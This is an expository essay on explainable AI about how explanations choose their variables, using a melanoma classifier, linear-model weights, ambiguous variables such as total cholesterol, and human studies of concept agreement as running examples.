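# Conceptual variables in interpretable explanations: intuitive concepts, decomposability and the needs of decision makers

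## Explanations and the variables they use

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A doctor may want to know why a program rated a mole as suspicious, or a loan applicant may want to know why a bank's software turned her down. Any explanation has to cite at least one explanatory variable, which is a quantity or property presented as making a difference to the model's output. Examples are the brightness of some dots in a photograph, the colour of the mole and the applicant's income. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, point out that researchers seldom consider which variables to use, and often adopt them from earlier methods without asking whether they suit the problem.

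### What a model takes in and gives out

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples as closely as possible. For example, the developers of a skin lesion classifier might collect several thousand photographs with their diagnoses and train the model to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from nevi, which are ordinary moles. After training, the parameters stay fixed. A user can then enter a new photograph and get a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that melanoma is more likely.

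The photograph is the input and the score is the output. A computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A feature is an input to a model, either raw, like one of these numbers, or computed from raw data, like the average hue of the lesion. Some models work from a few dozen computed features. A deep neural network usually starts from the pixels and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the network's internal activations. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), in a set of university lecture slides called *Concept-based explanations*, give the conventional picture, in which the first layer detects edges, the next ones find parts, and the highest detect whole objects. But nobody assigns meanings to the activations during ordinary training, so each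 is identified only by its position in a list.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes two routes to understanding a model, transparency and post hoc interpretability. People can understand a transparent model without a separate explanation. A short decision tree is the usual example, since a person could work through the whole calculation by hand. One form of transparency, decomposability, requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. Developers produce post hoc explanations after training, for models that were not designed for human understanding. This lets them keep an accurate but opaque model, though Lipton warns that the explanations may be plausible and misleading, much as an admissions officer may cite "leadership" for a decision made on other grounds.

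An explanation is a statement that contains variables, whichever method produces it. For a linear model, the statement is a list of weights, each giving how much the score rises when one feature increases by one unit. It can also be a rule, as in the melanoma system from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), which infers melanoma when it detects at least two characteristics from a fixed list. Feature-importance methods give each feature a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the output, such as a higher income that would have led to a loan being approved.

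Explanation by example also relies on variables, but it doesn't name them. The program presents a few earlier lesions that resemble the new one, and they must resemble it in some respect. In the method that Lipton describes, the program finds these nearest neighbours by comparing internal activations, so the reader has to guess what the variables are.

LIME, a widely used explanation method, shows how an explanation depends on the choice of variables. For images, it divides the photograph into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It then hides random subsets of the patches, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. They apply to patches only because someone chose to divide the image that way; for text the units would be words, and for a table they would be ranges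 of a column, such as age groups. Sokol and Flach call this translated form of the data an interpretable representation. They argue that it controls how complex the explanation will seem and even which question the explanation answers. It also introduces assumptions. For example, an image classifier cannot process a picture with a hole in it, so LIME fills each hidden patch with its average colour, and the measured influence of a patch depends partly on that choice of colour.

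### One lesion, explained three ways

Suppose the skin-lesion classifier gives a patient's mole a high melanoma score, and someone asks why. An explanation in pixels would normally be a saliency map, an image whose brightest areas are those where a small change would most alter the output. The map shows a dermatologist where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. Chen and colleagues list colour, texture and shape among the possibilities.

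Chanda and colleagues describe how this can mislead a careful doctor. The map highlights the lower left of the lesion, where she finds a feature of real diagnostic value and concludes that the model relied on it. But she cannot tell whether the model relied on something else in the same area, such as a ruler or a surgical ink mark. Many signs of melanoma are also hard to point at. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues note in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that properties such as an irregular pigment network or several colours overlap in space or spread across the whole image.

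The map gives the patient little except some reassurance that the program responded to the mole and not the background. It is more useful to a developer, who needs to check this. Chanda and colleagues checked it by comparing the average influence of pixels inside the lesion with that of pixels outside it. The ratio was 35.9 for their system and 4.1 for an ordinary classifier.

An explanation can also use computed texture statistics such as contrast, which is exactly defined but is not a sign of melanoma that a doctor would recognise. Its formula is Σ(i − j)²P(i, j), where P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs in which one pixel has grey level i and the other has grey level j. A pair of equal greys adds nothing to the sum, and a pair three levels apart counts nine times as much as a pair one level apart, so rough surfaces score high. *Integration of handcrafted and deep-level features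 to improve skin disease detection* gives a contrast of 0.298 for melanoma and 0.167 for hives, but an even higher value, 0.311, for a group of viral infections.

Other statistics are further from ordinary experience. In *Ensemble feature selection and tabular data augmentation with generative adversarial networks*, the most relevant features of a melanoma model include WP_coif1_aah_std, luv_kurt_v and GLDS_Entropy, and high values of the first make the model more likely to predict melanoma. Neither a dermatologist nor a patient can look at a mole and judge whether its WP_coif1_aah_std is high, so they can't confirm or dispute the explanation, even though the model is linear and linear models are often called interpretable. The statistics are convenient for the developer, who can recompute them on any image and test whether they shift when the clinic buys a new camera. Some computed features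 are more familiar, and the same list includes hsv_mean_h, which is the average hue.

In the third version, the explanation consists of concepts, categories or properties that people can recognise in examples and reason with. An Engineers Ireland news article on recent research gives "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as concepts that a clinician might suggest for melanoma. If the explanation attributes a high score to clustered brown dots, the dermatologist can look for them. If they are absent, or present but harmless, she has a reason to set the output aside. The patient can at least follow the words and ask about them. However, this is not yet the usual practice in the field. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review of skin-cancer software, counts image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers and text in dermatologists'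 own concepts in only 8.

To test whether the third version leads to better diagnoses, Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation in dermatological terms. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on nevi, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance, although the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. A later study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Both experiments compare an explanation in concepts with no explanation, rather than with one in pixels or texture statistics, so they cannot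 show how much of the effect comes from the choice of variables.

Explanations limited to familiar concepts can hide from developers some of what a classifier relies on. DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps, by generating pairs of nearly identical images, one of which the classifier scored as benign and the other as malignant. Two dermatologists wrote down every difference they noticed, without a fixed list to choose from. Darker pigmentation of the lesion came up most often, as one would hope, but they also recorded hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole picture. An explanation restricted to the textbook signs of melanoma would have left out the tint, which a developer would want to know about because it probably reflects lighting or camera settings.

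### What would have happened otherwise

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward gave the informal phrase "making a difference" a definite sense in an account of scientific explanation that several writers have since applied to AI. Its central idea is that an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions, which ask how the outcome would have changed if some variable had taken another value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

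Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the height of a plant as a simple case:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U,

where U stands for unknown sources of error. This is no law of nature, and it will fail for other plants and in extreme conditions. It still explains the height of this plant, provided that it gives roughly the right answer about what a different amount of water or fertilizer would have done.

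To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one needs a generalization that connects changes in X with changes in Y, and the fact that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalization must yield y for x, and must correctly yield a different value of Y for at least one other value of X. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, restates this for an opaque algorithm b with input X₁. An explanation of the output is a generalization G whose result for X₁ matches b(X₁) within a chosen margin of error, and which also matches b for some other input X₂ that has a different output.

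Buijsman takes the generalization to be essential, so he disagrees with those who define an explanation as just a counterfactual. He cites a classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana" but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual is true and close to the original case, but the reader cannot use it to predict what the classifier will do with the next picture. Defenders of bare counterfactuals can reply that these are much easier to compute and that people will supply the rule themselves, but people may well supply the wrong one. Buijsman points to an experiment in which users typically generalized incorrectly from a set of single-case explanations.

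The "cause" in such an explanation is a cause of the model's output, not of the disease. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that in close-up images, more hair on the surrounding skin typically went with a benign prediction. An accurate explanation of the prediction would have to mention the hair, even though hair does not make a lesion harmless.

An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. Giving a plant more water is an intervention on water, but not if the water comes from a high-pressure hose, in Hitchcock and Woodward's example, because the jet damages the plant directly and its height no longer reflects the effect of water alone. An intervention must also be independent of other influences on the outcome. If a gardener waters only the plants that stand in the sun, the comparison mixes the effects of water and sunlight. A randomized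 experiment avoids this by letting chance decide which plants get more water.

One can intervene on a trained model's input by overwriting a pixel's value, but intervening on a concept is harder. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm their findings by changing one attribute at a time. They could do this for the pink tint, because a program can shift the colour of an image by a set amount, and they altered 20,260 images this way. Pinker versions lowered the malignancy scores of one classifier, DeepDerm, by as much as 0.17, and raised those of another, Scanoma. They had no such tool for most of the other attributes. They report that no existing technique can reliably add an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else. The variables that are easiest to manipulate in isolation therefore tend to be the ones that people find least informative.

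One way around the difficulty is to intervene inside the model. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its output from them alone. The model had mistaken a lesion for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, after wrongly predicting the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept to zero, the output changed to the correct diagnosis. The experiment intervenes cleanly on the model's own variable, but it does not establish whether that variable stands for what a dermatologist means by those words.

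Woodward's definition also does not settle which variables to use. The red value of one pixel, GLDS_Entropy and "clustered brown dots" might each figure in a true generalization about the same classifier. The choice between them depends on whether the variable matches a concept people already have, whether it is at the right level of generality, and whether it is useful to the particular reader. People already have a concept of clustered brown dots, but not of GLDS_Entropy. A single pixel is too specific to be worth citing, while "looks abnormal" would be too general to distinguish one lesion from another. A pink tint matters a great deal to the developer who has to repair the classifier, but hardly at all to a patient deciding whether to have the mole removed.

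## Decomposability, or whether every part of a model has a meaning

A linear model that uses GLDS_Entropy involves nothing harder than multiplication and addition, but a dermatologist still cannot say what it does with a mole. It therefore fails Lipton's test of decomposability, an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For a node in a decision tree, this might be the plain description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, one could describe each weight as the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. (The similar term K-decomposable, for a set that one can split without lengthening its shortest description, applies to variables and not to models.)

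Lipton distinguishes decomposability from two other forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on new data, but Lipton notes that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks.

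A model can have one of these properties without the others. A three-node decision tree that tests columns called V7, V12 and V19 is simulatable, because a person can work through it by hand, but it isn't decomposable, because the columns have no stated meaning. A linear model with 10,000 well-named columns may be decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree.

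Because the definition covers inputs, it rules out some models that people routinely call interpretable. A bank may remove the column names from its data to protect its customers, or a developer may compute features so complex that only she knows what they measure. A linear model trained on either kind of data is not decomposable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also states that the interpretability of a linear model depends partly on whether its features are meaningful.

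Some later writers leave this requirement out. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, require only that one can analyse each component independently, and they count linear models as decomposable because every feature has its own weight. The GLDS_Entropy model would meet this definition. The definition is easier to check, but a model can satisfy it even if a doctor can't compare any of the model's parts with what she sees.

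### Weights that depend on the other columns

Familiar feature names do not guarantee that the weights have a simple meaning. Lipton warns that weights are fragile, because they depend on which other features the developer included and how she prepared them. In his example of a flu risk model, the association between flu and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

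An example with invented numbers shows how the sign can flip. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and half are at high risk because they are very old, very young or immunodeficient. Most of the high-risk patients get vaccinated, while most of the others don't.

| Group | Patients | Flu cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, vaccinated | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| High risk, unvaccinated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
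| Low risk, vaccinated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Low risk, unvaccinated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Within each risk group, the vaccinated patients have a flu rate 5 percentage points lower. But 145 of the 500 vaccinated patients get flu (29%), compared with 80 of the 500 unvaccinated (16%). A linear regression with vaccination as its only feature therefore gives

flu risk = 0.16 + 0.13 × vaccinated.

If the developer adds a column for high risk, the same data give

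flu risk = 0.10 − 0.05 × vaccinated + 0.30 × high risk.

The weight of vaccination has fallen from +0.13 to −0.05. The drop of 0.18 equals the weight of the added column, 0.30, times 0.6, the difference between the share of high-risk patients among the vaccinated (80%) and the unvaccinated (20%).

Both equations are correct, since each is the best linear prediction from the columns it has. The vaccination weight in the first equation compares all vaccinated patients with all unvaccinated ones, while the weight in the second compares vaccinated and unvaccinated patients with the same level of risk. An intuitive explanation of the weight therefore has to mention the other columns. A reader who sees only "vaccinated: +0.13" may well conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

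Sometimes "strength of association" is simply the wrong description of a weight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, an accurate model has to correct for age, and so it gives weight to a feature that has no association with the disease. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. In an invented version, the model computes

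score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100.

A 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 130 scores 10. Changing only his age to 60 drops the score to 0. But if he really were 60, his blood pressure would normally be 10 points higher, and the score would still be 10. Haufe and colleagues conclude that an auditor who sees only a non-zero weight on sex in a hiring model cannot tell whether the model exploits a link between sex and job performance or removes the influence of sex from another column.

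A linear model's weights are still accurate about the model. In the shorter flu equation, ticking the box for vaccination does raise the output by 0.13, but that isn't a reason to avoid the vaccine. Similarly, hair in a photograph can lower a melanoma score without making the lesion harmless. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) separates questions about a model from questions about the world. This distinction limits what decomposability can offer, because the explanation that comes naturally to a doctor or patient is usually about the disease, and a weight may not support it.

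Correlated columns are a problem even for a reader who only wants to understand the model, because the developer could easily have ended up with a different one. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, examine models that pass each feature through its own curve and add up the results. They generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three variables, X₁, X₅ and X₆. X₅ was the square of another variable, X₃, plus a little noise. A model trained on the three direct causes had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced X₅ with X₃, the error was 0.539. The two models predict about equally well, but their explanations use different variables. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several such models instead of just one.

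### A familiar name with no single effect

A well-known quantity may have no definite effect, as Spirtes and Scheines show in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* using total cholesterol. Most patients have heard of total cholesterol, so as an input it seems to pass Lipton's test easily. Its two main components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, so the instruction "raise total cholesterol" is ambiguous.

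Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's risk of heart disease in percent is

10 + 0.1 × (LDL − 100) − 0.2 × (HDL − 50),

and ignore the smaller components of the total. Patient A has an LDL of 160 and an HDL of 40. Patient B has an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 80. Both have a total of 200, but A's risk is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18% and B's is 10 + 2 − 6 = 6%. Raising either patient's total by 20 adds 2 percentage points to the risk if the increase is all LDL, and takes away 4 if it is all HDL.

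A randomized trial would not expose the problem. It would give one number for the effect of total cholesterol, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show how much this number depended on the particular diet or drug. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds that statisticians cannot adjust for LDL as they would for a confounder. Once they hold LDL fixed, a change in the total is just a change in HDL. The remedy is to replace the total with LDL and HDL.

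The example simplifies the medicine. According to *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond*, a review of inherited lipid disorders, genetically raised HDL did not reduce the risk of coronary heart disease, and drugs designed to raise HDL failed in trials. *A Comprehensive Review of the Genetics of Dyslipidemias* describes the genetic evidence as mixed. But even if HDL had no effect, the total would still be ambiguous, because an increase would be harmful if it came from LDL but not if it came from HDL.

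Whether the word "cholesterol" is ambiguous in an explanation of a model depends on the model's inputs. If the model takes only total cholesterol, a change in that number has one definite effect on the output. If it takes LDL and HDL separately and the explanation combines them as "cholesterol", the explanation is easier to read, but the reader can't work out what a higher value would have done to the output.

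Dong proposes two conditions for a well-defined intervention on a variable X, where the aim is to learn its effect on Y:

1. The effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions that one can conceive of, even if nobody could carry them out.
2. With the resources they have, researchers can identify this effect from the intervention actually available, either directly or by some indirect method, without too much ambiguity.

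As a cause of heart disease, total cholesterol fails the first condition. Obesity may fail only the second. People who lose weight through exercise may have a lower death rate than people who lose it through dieting, and the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman concluded that health policy should focus on such behaviours rather than on obesity itself. Dong replies that side effects may explain the difference, since exercise also improves health in ways unrelated to weight. If researchers can estimate and subtract these side effects, obesity may have a definite effect after all. Race is a harder case, because people disagree about what it consists of and therefore about what changing it would involve. Dong recommends not using it as a cause by default.

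Both conditions apply to a pair of variables, so a variable can be suitable for studying one outcome and not another. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so everyone with a medium total has a probability of 0.3, whatever the mixture. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. A developer therefore cannot certify a column as meaningful for every outcome. Dong does not advise splitting every variable as finely as possible, because coarse variables are easier to measure and apply to more cases, and some ambiguity is tolerable.

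### Measuring decomposability

Lipton offers no way to measure whether an explanation is intuitive. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure this with an online survey on 1,000 randomly generated mathematical formulas. 334 students, academics, and Reddit and Twitter users responded. Each person answered four questions about simulatability and four about decomposability, for a total of 2,672 answers.

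The simulatability questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. For decomposability, people had to say how a formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval and the others stay fixed. One question was about 5 times the square root of sin(x − 3.14), for x between −1 and 1. The correct answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined, because sin(x − 3.14) is negative for positive x and a negative number has no real square root.

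Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings.

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and powers, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to another. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points. Applying a sine to part of a formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if this creates a nesting. Size therefore matters much less than the kind of operation, although developers often use size as their only measure of complexity. The model fits moderately well, accounting for about half of the variation, but it is based on only 73 data points.

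A larger limitation of the survey as a test of decomposability is that its variables had names like x₁ and x₂ and stood for nothing, so none of the formulas was decomposable in Lipton's sense. The answers show whether people can follow the effect of one part while the rest stays fixed, which is closer to the definition Billa et al. use. Virgolin and colleagues also pooled both kinds of question into one score, so their formula gives no separate estimate for decomposability.

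### Grouping columns into concepts

When a table has many overlapping columns, one could explain a model in terms of groups of columns. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) does this for a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate an opaque one. It uses "concept" for any group of related columns, a looser sense than a category that people can recognise in examples. Either an expert defines the groups, or a program groups columns when every pair has a correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value.

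Renard and colleagues used 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, which the database's documentation sorts into eight categories, such as housing, prices and the labour market. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, to predict whether unemployment would fall, and then trained single trees to imitate the forest. Each node in these single trees applies several tests and checks whether a case passes a minimum number of them. In TREPAN, an older method, the tests in a node can use any columns of the data, whereas in a Concept Tree they all use columns from one group.

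The table gives the results for nodes with up to three tests. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the forest made the same prediction.

| Surrogate | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Tree, expert groups | 69% ± 9 | 76% ± 4 |
| Concept Tree, correlation groups | 72% ± 11 | 75% ± 5 |
| TREPAN | 68% ± 8 | 72% ± 6 |

The differences are too small to rank the methods, and TREPAN did better than both kinds of Concept Tree when each node had a single test. The restriction seems to reduce performance only slightly when nodes are larger. Renard and colleagues relied on the judgement of economic experts about whether the trees are easier to understand, and did not test readers.

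Grouping helps with the arbitrary choice between correlated columns. In the TREPAN tree, one node used the growth of civilian employment and its neighbour used the growth of non-farm employment, although the two are nearly interchangeable. The correlation-based tree makes this clear by putting them in one group. But a group chosen by an expert can have the same problem as total cholesterol. The labour market category contains both civilian employment and the unemployment rate, which usually move in opposite directions, so a reader who learns that the labour market matters most still doesn't know what kind of change would alter the prediction. She has to look at the individual tests inside the node, which the Concept Tree keeps.

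### Whether the parts add up

Tull and colleagues hold that a model is interpretable, however large it is, if every part of it has a clear meaning. They regard size as an important but separate matter. A person may need software to trace a particular decision through a huge set of rules, but each step in the trace will make sense. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, go further and claim that complete decomposability includes simulatability.

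Lipton's definitions do not support that claim, since a person may understand each of 10,000 weights without being able to carry out the calculation. Tull and colleagues' position is easier to defend because it concerns what a person can look up, not what she can keep in mind. It suits an auditor with a week to examine one disputed decision. It is less useful to someone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next case, or to a social worker who has a few minutes to consult a child welfare model with over 400 features.

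Interactions between features make the difficulty worse. A model with 400 features has 79,800 pairs. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes that a reader can ignore the combinations if the features satisfy independent additivity, which requires the explanation of several features together to be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. The paper applies this condition to features extracted from a neural network's internal activations, but it makes sense for table columns too. The longer flu equation satisfies this condition as an account of the model's output, because vaccination contributes −0.05 whatever the patient's risk group.

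When features interact, even the separate contributions may not be fixed. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that one can move effects between single features and their interactions without changing any prediction. Take an invented score that is 1 for smokers exposed to asbestos and 0 for everyone else. With s = 1 for smokers and a = 1 for people exposed to asbestos, one can write it as

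score = s × a,

or as

score = 0.25 + 0.5(s − 0.5) + 0.5(a − 0.5) + (s − 0.5)(a − 0.5).

These two versions are the same function, but smoking has no effect of its own in the first and adds half a point in the second. Lengerich and colleagues choose between such versions by counting as interaction only what no smaller set of features can represent. If half the population is exposed to asbestos, independently of smoking, then smoking has an effect of 0.5. If only a tenth is exposed, the effect is 0.1. So the meaning of the smoking term depends on the population as well as on the model.

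Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that, whatever a model's size, even perfect descriptions of its parts will not add up to an explanation of the whole if it is divided in the wrong places. They imagine a network that identifies both an animal and its colour. In the original layout, the two calculations are tangled together, so each part is complicated to describe. The network can be rearranged, without changing its outputs, so that one part identifies the animal and another the colour, and both then have short descriptions. A network's layers are convenient places to divide it, but they may not match the steps that a person would find meaningful.

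Gauderis and colleagues also set a stricter standard for describing a part. They require that one could rebuild each part from its description, to within a chosen margin of error. "A mathematical function" is true of every part but useless as an explanation, and it would not meet this standard. If the margin is zero, the rebuilt parts together must reproduce the whole model. With a looser margin, small errors in hundreds of parts can accumulate. The labels on a Concept Tree's nodes would fail this test on their own, because nobody could reconstruct a set of numerical thresholds from the words "labour market".

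## What makes a variable correspond to a human concept

A developer can give any variable a familiar name, as with the "labour market" nodes of a Concept Tree. Whether the variable matches the concept people associate with that name depends partly on what a concept is, which philosophers and psychologists have studied for much longer than computer scientists have.

### How people sort things into categories

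The oldest answer is the classical theory, which holds that a concept is a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that, on this theory, a concept consists of simpler concepts that give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to apply. The stock example is "bachelor", which applies to all unmarried men and to nothing else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* adds that the conditions must hold in every possible case. Even if all the bachelors in a village owned dogs, owning a dog wouldn't be part of the definition.

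The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that few attempts to define concepts have succeeded, so a developer usually can't compute a concept by checking each condition in its definition and combining the results. Even a rule such as "melanoma if at least two characteristics on this list are present" requires someone to define the characteristics, such as an irregular pigment network.

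In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people use prototypes instead. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a prototype as a set of properties that members of a category typically have. Birds typically fly, and although a penguin doesn't, it has enough of the other properties to count as an atypical bird. People categorize atypical members more slowly and less accurately, so a developer who compares a variable with people's judgements only on typical examples will probably overestimate how well they match. A related theory is that people remember a few examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new objects with them. This theory would favour explanations that present similar cases.

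People also rely on theories about causes. They know that the flu virus causes a runny nose, not just that the two occur together. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat. An image classifier's "skunk" variable depends only on the animal's appearance, so it would change if the appearance did. The same is true of "melanoma", which refers to a cancer rather than to how it looks. For such concepts, a variable computed from a photograph can at best match the visible evidence that people use.

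Most researchers now accept that people use prototypes, examples and theories to represent even a single category. Shea therefore distinguishes a concept, a mental representation that refers to something, from the conceptions a person stores with it. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles has a mistaken conception but is still thinking about arthritis. A variable could likewise pick out the right things without supporting the beliefs people have about them.

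In experiments published in 1976, Rosch and her colleagues also found that one level of generality, which Rosch called the basic level, comes most naturally to people. For example, people call an object a chair more readily than furniture or a kitchen chair. They can list many properties that chairs share but few that all furniture shares, and they can list hardly any more for kitchen chairs than for chairs in general. This suggests using basic-level terms by default in explanations to the general public, although specialists often find a more specific level just as natural.

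### Four tests of a match

People who call a variable understandable may mean any of four things:

- It has a name.
- It picks out the same examples as people do.
- Different people describe it in the same way.
- People draw the right inferences from it.

Having a name is the easiest criterion for a variable to meet, and the weakest evidence that it corresponds to a human concept. "Total cholesterol" is a familiar name for a quantity with no single effect on heart disease. A name also isn't necessary, since people seem to have some concepts they have no word for.

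Picking out the same examples is a stricter requirement, but two different concepts can share all their examples. Nearly every animal with a heart also has kidneys, yet a vet who learns that a drug damages the heart will expect different symptoms from one who learns that it damages the kidneys. Some philosophers identify a concept with two abilities, which for "cat" are telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about cats. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, cites evidence that some brain conditions impair people's ability to apply words to things but not their ability to make inferences with them, or the reverse.

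How similarly people describe a variable depends on how far they already agree about concepts. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked them questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 measurably different variants of meaning. Participants also expected more agreement than there was. However, these questions measure people's conceptions, and two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin can still agree about which birds are finches.

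Correct inferences matter most for an explanation, because it is meant to let the reader work out what would have happened otherwise. A dermatologist who reads that clustered brown dots raised the score will infer that the same lesion without the dots would have scored lower. If that is false, the explanation has misled her, even if the variable is well named and has matched her own labels on every image so far.

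### Measuring agreement between people

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, do not try to define a concept precisely. Instead, they list three properties that concepts in an explanation should have:

1. Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with it. A patch of stripes may qualify, but a single pixel usually doesn't.
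2. Coherency: examples of the concept look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts.
3. Importance: the concept must be present for the model to recognise members of a class correctly.

They tested the first two on concepts found by ACE, their method for grouping similar patches of images. To test coherency, they asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. People were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. These scores are too close to 100% to show which kind is better, but they do show that ACE's groups are visually coherent.

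In a test of meaningfulness, people described each group of patches in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. In one case, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They all saw the same patches, but those who wrote "human" or "person" would make different predictions about a photograph of someone from behind than those who wrote "face" or "head".

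Importance is different because it depends on the model. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. This was probably because of the training data, since 48 of the 50 basketball images they inspected contained a jersey. Training the same network on photographs of people playing in ordinary clothes would probably make jerseys less important, but it wouldn't change the concept of a jersey. Importance also varies between classes of the same model, since jerseys presumably don't help it recognise volcanoes. A variable can also be important to a model and mean nothing to anyone. Importance is therefore a sensible basis for choosing which concepts to include in an explanation, but not for deciding whether something is a concept.

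In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in more detail. They showed 58 people a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the matching concept among five candidates, each represented by example patches. Participants also used one or two words to describe each candidate they recognised. The researchers then converted the descriptions into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

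The table compares their method, ConEx, with ACE and MCD, another method that finds concepts automatically.

| Measure | ConEx | MCD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Concepts that people recognised | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Correct matches | 72% | 34% | 58% |

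A good set of concepts should score high on the first row and low on the second. The gap between the rows is 0.24 for ConEx, 0.08 for MCD and 0.07 for ACE. ConEx's lead in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between MCD and ACE could be. ConEx has a built-in advantage here because its concepts have names from the start. It begins with phrases that a language model suggests, such as "yellow beak", and then looks for matching regions in the images.

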